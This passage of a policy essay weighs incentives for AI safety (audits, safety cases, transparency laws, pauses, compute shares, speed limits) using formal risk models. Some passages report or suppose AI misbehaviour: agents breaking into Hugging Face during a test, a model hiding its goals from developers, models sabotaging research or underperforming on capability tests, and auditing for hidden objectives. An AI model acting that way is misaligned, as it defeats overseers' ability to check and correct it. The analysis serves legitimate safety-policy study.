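The last instrument requires a developer to present a safety case or pass an outside audit before it trains or releases a powerful model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. As in a conditional halt, the developer pays for safety research in order to proceed. This instrument needs no subsidy, and the reward grows with the model's commercial value.

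Fines are usually tiny by comparison. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. OpenAI expects to spend that much on computing power about every ten minutes this year. By the earlier estimate, a refusal that left a tenth of the company's computing power idle would waste about $96 million a week.

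Amodei proposes a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or withdraw models, but only for unacceptable risks in those areas. A public agency could run the tests, or private organizations could compete to run them under government inspection, which he calls "regulatory markets". His November essay extends the government's power to training and internal use. It suggests no specific capability thresholds, leaving those to a qualified agency.

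If a developer chooses and pays its own private tester, the tester that finds the fewest problems may get the most business. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave excellent ratings to mortgage securities whose sellers were paying them. The government could avoid this conflict by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the testers itself.

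A second problem is that developers will do whatever the test requires, whether or not it is useful. Amodei says Anthropic learned this from its own safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the largest dangers are missing from the list. A company can revise its list fairly quickly, but a legislature may take years. This is a serious problem for using permission rules to fund alignment research, because developers will pay for whatever research helps them pass.

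The standard could also protect the companies that helped write it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has made this complaint about the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). A rule that only the richest companies can satisfy would reduce the number of competitors. That might make the race less dangerous in some models of competition, but the regulator would then depend on a few companies for most of its expertise.

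American states have so far relied on disclosure. Anthropic supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, which Illinois passed in 2026, and Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required a yearly outside audit, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft stronger recommendations on AI safety. The three transparency laws expose bad safety plans to criticism and make it riskier for a company to ignore its own plan. They do not give regulators the power to block a model, which Amodei now wants them to have.

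Congress is considering stronger rules. InfoCom reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators. Three senators are also drafting a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce test models before release. In a policy statement, OpenAI asks governments to set shared "safety bars" for deciding when development should slow or stop. The September accord between the White House and six technology companies includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary. China's compulsory assessments of public AI services deal mainly with content.

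### Can safety rules be nearly free?

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that safer development need not be slower, because some policies would reduce risk "without meaningfully impacting innovation". Under their strategy, which they call radical optionality, governments would avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily to make sure they could write good ones quickly if needed.

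The policies include confidential reports to government, public safety plans, audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing and better security for models. Winter and Bullock's clearest example of a rule that puts little burden on companies is one the Biden administration proposed. By their account, about five companies would each have had to email the government once every few months, describing their safety tests and security. None of the companies objected to the basic idea when officials asked for comments. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

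They would accept almost any cost to taxpayers. They argue that if AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with only a 5 percent chance of helping is still worth paying for. The only downsides they think should worry governments are lost innovation and measures that backfire.

IFP takes a similar view of automated AI research, suggesting that developers could move resources toward making it safer, or toward wider use of existing models, while capabilities still improved much faster than they do today. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, which reviews light rules from a more worried perspective, concludes instead that they do slow progress somewhat, but that the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies this.

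Winter and Bullock are right about simple reporting, which costs companies almost nothing. But information reduces risk only when somebody acts on it. If an audit shows that a model is dangerous and the company holds it back for three months, the audit has slowed progress, and the delay may be most of the audit's benefit. Their claim is easier to defend when the company can fix the problem while other work continues. For example, a report that one developer's training tasks reward cheating could lead its rivals to check their own tasks without pausing other work. Winter and Bullock would also clarify competition law so that companies could share such findings safely.

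Most of the money in their strategy would go to government expertise and testing rather than alignment research, but the strategy could make the other instruments work better. Courts cannot punish near misses they never hear about, and a required safety share means little if nobody checks it. Whistleblowers can help with both problems. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those responsible for assessing or managing such risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law.

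Transparency can give a company an incentive to fix misalignment it has found and kept quiet about, but it can't reveal misalignment the company doesn't know about. If a model hides its goals from its developer, the developer's reports will be wrong even though they are honest, and it will take research to find the problem.

### What an incentive has to do

An incentive can make fast development safer only if it pays for results that outsiders can check. A safety share and most grants measure effort. Discoveries of misalignment that nobody has seen are the hardest results to reward, but there is at least one promising approach. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. A government could pay for methods that find such planted faults in new models, using different faults each time so that teams could not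 prepare for them. Methods that pass this test might still not find faults that arise naturally, especially in a model that acts to conceal them.

The incentive must also bind developers wherever they work. A country can apply audits and liability to every model sold to its people, so a company cannot escape them by moving its offices. But a model can do harm without being sold. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and a company can use a dangerous model internally for months. Rules on training and internal use therefore have to apply at data centers, including foreign ones, which depends on treaties or control over the chip supply. The rules must also cover the right developers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the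 final training run for the model behind its R1. They would let an agency update the definition of a covered model without a new law.

Finally, the developer has to pay before a catastrophe, because damages awarded afterwards are too late and too small. Insurance premiums, required shares and refused permissions all cost a company money beforehand, and so do damages for near misses if they are awarded often enough. The money must also reach researchers in time. If an annual grant programme skips a year, researchers may wait two years for funding while developers release several generations of models.

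Permission to train is the incentive that puts the most pressure on a developer at the right moment, because the developer's next source of income depends on getting it. But it also relies more than any other incentive on a test that can distinguish a safe model from one that only looks safe. Without such a test, a regulator must either approve models on weak evidence, which allows fast but dangerous development, or refuse them, which slows or halts development.

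## How much safety does a delay buy, and when should it come?

A regulator that refuses unsafe models delays development, often without knowing for how long. Whether the delay lowers total risk depends on how much danger each month of safety research removes and how much danger waiting adds. Both change as models improve, so the timing of a delay can matter as much as its length.

### Four ways to slow a company down

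AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, about a week after the employees' statement on pacing. It sets out four rules that the American government could impose on its own companies:

- A pause on improving models. Companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training.
- Minimum shares. Companies would use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
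- A lag. Companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A risk limit. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 percent a month.

The pause is the simplest option to enforce, and the group treats it as a stopgap. During the pause, companies could still prepare training data and find cheaper ways to run existing models.

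If companies must devote a minimum share to safety research, it has to be distinguished from capability research. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used the share to improve its models would then be spending its own resources on improvements its competitors could copy. But companies would keep their best methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which could make the research less relevant to frontier models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked.

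The lag is several times longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed. It postpones the moment when a model could sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself. It also slows development most when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose the lag.

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk limit would be the best rule if governments could run it well. Companies would gain by choosing a safer method even if it needed ten times as much computing power, and they could move faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. But assessors would have to estimate a danger that nobody has measured, under pressure from the companies they assess. The rule also rewards low near-term risk, which may do little for long-term alignment research. A limit of 1 percent a month is also very high by the standards of other industries.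 American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, so it plans for roughly a year of delay. An agreement with China could extend that to years or decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's proposal for such an agreement, includes a threat to destroy computing power, which would limit the overhang if the agreement collapsed.

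### What a month of safety research removes

The economist Gan has applied these rules to a single laboratory, over the same 18-month transition he used for the race between companies. The transition starts once AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months.

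The danger at any moment is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk comes from having the current model, and step risk from advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each 0.69 added to it halves the hazard of every later model. At the usual safety share, S grows by about 0.086 a month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. With a different share, S grows at a multiple of that rate:

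learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Learning is 2.74 times as fast if all the computing power goes to safety. If none does, learning continues at half speed, because the laboratory still learns from the models it runs.

Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan sets it to 1 when a month of ordinary research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard, but the true value could be much higher or lower. He calculated the 8.3 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which the risk of AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a good risk limit. He treats the difference as the effect of a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research. Because this effect is an input to the model, the results are not evidence that a year's delay works this well. The model can still show how the benefit changes with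 funding and timing.

The next table applies his formula to a pause at the start, after which the laboratory develops AI at its original pace. It shows the remaining chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

| Length of pause | All computing power serves customers | Freed computing power goes to safety | Same, with safety research half as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 66% | 37% | 55% |
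| 12 months | 57% | 15% | 38% |
| 24 months | 41% | 3% | 16% |

A six-month pause that moves the freed computing power to safety research removes slightly more risk than a two-year pause in which the laboratory only serves customers. This supports both the accelerationists' complaint that a halt is of little use if nobody funds research and the reply that a funded halt could reduce risk a great deal. Even the first column may be too favorable, since it assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power. If learning stopped completely, a 12-month pause would raise the risk to nearly 76 percent, because the world would live with the existing model for another year with no benefit.

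### Two promises that may conflict

Advocates of pacing usually promise to limit both danger and delay. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. In his scenario, the hazard may never exceed 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months late, so the laboratory has at most 30 months.

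Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down to the ceiling, research must halve it about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power 5.8 is about 57. With all computing power in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months, which fits into the 30 available. If research is less productive, it takes proportionally longer, so both promises are possible only if

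safety productivity ≥ 17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57

If research might be only half as productive as the fitted value, no rule can guarantee both promises, and the regulator would have to accept more danger or more delay. However, a stricter ceiling adds less research time than one might expect. A ceiling half as high requires one more halving, which adds 2.9 months of full-time research and raises the minimum productivity to about 0.67.

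The 0.57 is too generous, because a laboratory that used all its resources for safety research for 30 months would have none left to build the final model.

### Learn, then replay

Gan's plan takes advantage of the growth in computing power. For a year, the laboratory does only safety research. It then follows its original development path, 12 months late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so research that would have taken half of the laboratory's chips now takes one eighth. The laboratory can keep using the other seven eighths for safety research.

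This plan keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69. Most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step risk. The lower figure includes only the danger of having the final model, but the laboratory must also survive the last advance toward it. That doubles the hazard, which must then be halved once more. If safety productivity is between the two figures, we can't tell from this analysis whether a better plan exists.

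If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, which is below the fitted value, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. At the fitted productivity, the risk is 2 percent under the plan and 75 percent at full speed. Comparing 8 percent with 75 percent understates the improvement, because full-speed development is also more dangerous when safety research is less productive.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and for 30 months they receive nothing. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the laboratory can instead learn for 7.5 months and then give customers about 39 percent of its computing power. This reduces their five-year loss to 4.1 percent. The risk is again 8 percent, because the laboratory does only as much safety research as it needs to keep the promises.

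The stricter plan has a serious financial weakness. Its laboratory sells nothing for two and a half years, yet its computing power keeps doubling every six months. A real company would need a government or very patient investors to pay for those chips. If the laboratory's computing power stopped growing, it could not repeat its earlier progress with an eighth of its chips, and the plan would lose much of its advantage.

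### Judgments and a fixed rival

All of these numbers rest on assumptions. The AI Futures Project chose its 75 and 40 percent as examples and says it is highly uncertain how difficult alignment is. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan lowers the ceiling by the same proportion. Gan also has to guess how danger rises with capability and how much dedicated computing power safety research needs.

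The length of the transition affects customers more than feasibility. If full-speed development takes 36 months, the minimum productivity falls slightly, to 0.50, but under the strict plan customers wait four years and so lose 43 percent of five-year services.

In the model, the rival is only a deadline, but a real rival might speed up on seeing the leader stop, or slow down because it had less to copy. The model's laboratory also obeys every rule, and the danger ends once the final AI model exists. If that AI model remained dangerous, the risks would be higher than those given here.

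### Which rule removes the most risk?

The model is more useful for comparing rules, because the same uncertain inputs apply to all of them. Gan sets every rule to cause one year of delay, except the safety floor, which causes none. The safety floor moves computing power from customers to safety research until safety research has a quarter of the total, without taking any from capability research. He also varies the assumptions about safety research while keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The table shows the risk that remains.

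| Rule | Basic scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Its productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Pause that funds safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Safety floor, no delay | 46% | 68% | 39% |
| Pause that serves only customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | 10% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 56% |

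In the basic scenario, a pause that funds safety research reduces the risk by 55 percentage points, while a pause that serves only customers reduces it by 12. Acceleration with a required safety share reduces it by 29 points without delaying any capability. By this comparison, a pause with safety research is the safest option, followed by acceleration with a required safety share, and then a pause without research.

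Both pauses leave more risk here than in the earlier table because the laboratory resumes with all the chips it has gained and develops faster than before, which gives researchers less time. Suppose it pauses for a year at the start and only serves customers. It finishes 5.2 months late, so development takes about 11 months after the pause. Researchers learn at half speed during the pause, so that year adds six months' worth of learning, for a total of about 17 months' worth. This is slightly less than the 18 they would have had without a pause. The risk still falls somewhat, since the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. But the faster development could cancel that benefit if step risk rises more than in proportion to speed, as people who worry about an overhang believe.

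The ceiling on monthly risk does badly in the basic scenario, even though it directly limits danger. The laboratory develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling at about month 13, then slows just enough to stay there until month 30. Those 17 months alone add 17 × 0.0492, or about 0.83, to cumulative risk. The ceiling performs far better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, because the extra months then come when research achieves the most.

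A slowdown can also increase risk. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by 5 points and the lag would raise it by 17, in both cases entirely through extra state risk.

The safety floor spares capability research, but that may not be the best way to fund safety. In a companion paper, Gan finds that customers lose less if the chips come from capability research once it uses more than about 64 percent of the total. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At a company like that, customers could lose less if safety were funded by slowing capability research, even if they could use every chip freed when development ended.

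### Why an early month is usually worth more

A short pause has a simple value in Gan's model:

value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × risk still ahead) − danger of standing still

At the start, almost all of the risk is still ahead and the current model is fairly harmless. A one-month pause then reduces cumulative risk by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, with ordinary safety research, and by 0.255 if the freed computing power goes to safety research. The benefit shrinks the later the pause comes. After month 16.7, even a pause that redirects computing power to safety research adds more risk than it removes, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer.

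The decline matters because most of the danger comes late and builds quickly. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, so the laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which also carry three quarters of the risk. At the end, the hazard is 1.2 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it stayed at that level for a month.

Waiting to pause may help because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and because lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. The table shows tests of both possibilities using a single 12-month pause, with safety research funded during the pause and development resuming at its original pace afterward.

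| Productivity of safety research on the final model | Early knowledge that still works on the final model | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A large rise in productivity justifies waiting to pause only if early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, an immediate pause leaves only 3 percentage points more risk than the best-timed one, or about 6 points more if the whole transition takes 36 months. In this model, pausing too late adds much more risk than pausing too early.

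The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view. It criticizes minimum shares because most of the extra time comes when AI is less capable. It would rather slow down later, when haste is more dangerous and AI can help with alignment and governance. The disagreement is mostly about how well knowledge from weaker models carries over to stronger ones. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested produced methods that also worked on larger models, which favors starting early, but some failures appear only in the newest models, which favors starting later.

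However, Gan uses "early" to mean just after AI has automated software engineering. His model begins there, so we can't use it to judge whether an even earlier pause would be better.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

Bostrom argues for a pause near the end of development. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. In his simplest model, which compares only life expectancies, a launch can be worthwhile at a risk of death of up to about 97 percent. For instance, a person with 40 years left who would live 1,400 years after a success breaks even at roughly that risk, because 3 percent of 1,400 is 42.

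He doesn't present this as an acceptable risk. More detailed versions account for safety progress, a preference for the near future, and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. For many of the values he tries, the best course is to move quickly until human-level AI exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Each month of a pause at that point can achieve more because researchers have the strongest possible model to study and to use in their work.

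The first half of this plan is fast largely because Bostrom weighs the interests of people now alive. During each year of delay, people die whom superintelligence might have saved, and those deaths count heavily in his calculation. They don't count for someone who only wants the lowest probability of catastrophe. Bostrom had also planned to study which timing minimizes existential risk, but he left that for future work. When a critic predicted that people would use the paper to defend acceleration, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that its moral perspective is the correct one. His tolerance for risk therefore doesn't show that acceleration is safer, but his reason for placing a pause late could still be right.

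The main difficulty with a late pause is that having the finished system is itself dangerous. In Gan's scenario, state risk at the end is 0.6 a month, so keeping the final model for a month would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, when the system has fewer opportunities to do harm. If a company can keep the system securely contained, the danger of waiting could be much lower and a late pause much more attractive. A late pause therefore needs reliable containment as much as good alignment research, and the breach of Hugging Face is evidence against relying on containment.

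### A speed limit in place of a date

A regulator could limit how far the technology advances in each period instead of choosing one date for a long pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model this option, assuming that nobody knows at first whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. People learn which it is by expanding the technology and by waiting. Expansion produces information sooner, but it can't be reversed if the technology turns out to be harmful. The company developing the technology is too willing to take risks because it gains more than society does from a success or suffers less from a failure.

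The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows. It then makes that path the maximum, though the company can always go more slowly. The limit adapts to the evidence. The regulator might allow a moderate advance this year, then a larger one if the results are reassuring, or none after a serious accident.

The speed limit works because the company may know more than the regulator. If the company has private reasons for optimism, it still goes no faster than the limit. If it has bad news, or expects to learn something important by waiting, it may choose to slow down. Since the company is more eager to take risks than society, anything that persuades it to wait would also have persuaded society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model, including taxes on faster progress, gives a better worst-case guarantee. A few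 other rules match it, but the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace later.

That last property helps answer the worry that governments will abandon a pacing rule when it becomes inconvenient. But the proof assumes a regulator with stable aims, and an election or a panic about China could change them. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out competition. It also doesn't determine what the speed limit should be, and a complete stop could be right if the evidence were bad enough. The June 2026 version suggests that the world may still be some distance from needing any such policy, partly because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month.

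The model can also account for safety research by letting a harmful technology become safe over time. The same kind of limit is still best, and the regulator has another reason to make it slow.

### Would anyone recognize the right moment?

Any plan to wait and then stop depends on someone recognizing when to stop. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. A company would reach this point when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Group members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The group warns that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or that AI may pass more dangerous milestones before experts agree it has passed this one. Companies might also train a model to do badly on tests of its research ability. The group thinks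 auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and checking how the company had trained it.

By Gan's numbers, a late pause might work only if it starts within a short window. If safety research becomes three times as productive, half of early knowledge goes out of date, and the law sets a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard below the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one starts after the laboratory has broken the ceiling. The window lasts about ten weeks, and a legislature could take longer than that to hold a committee hearing and vote.

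One answer is to write the decision down beforehand. IFP would define which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous, set thresholds for them, and give companies incentives to move resources into safer work once they pass one. This avoids the need to win a political argument during an emergency, but someone still has to measure whether a company has reached the threshold.

Rules written after an accident may also be bad. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, Antra imagines a 50% chance that an incident leads to good regulation and a 50% chance that it leads to rules that permanently damage alignment research, and asks why anyone would accept that bet. The odds are invented, and whether the bet is worth taking depends on how dangerous development is without new rules. But the risk of a badly written emergency law is a reason to design and test rules before they are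 needed.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues for acting now to build the ability to slow AI down, and says that even a limited or temporary slowdown can help. It also says supporters should be ready to reject a particular slowdown if its downsides are too great.

Some members of the AI Futures Project think beginning aggressive pacing today would clearly help, and others think it would help slightly or make little difference. An early start postpones the automation of software engineering by more than it lengthens the dangerous period afterward, and it could use up part of the American lead. But it would give regulators practice and give companies time to improve their security, so that China couldn't steal the most capable models as soon as they existed. All of the group's members support a moderate trial now, starting with a rule that 5 to 20 percent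 of computing power must go to published safety research, because the rule's details need the most testing and it does some good immediately.
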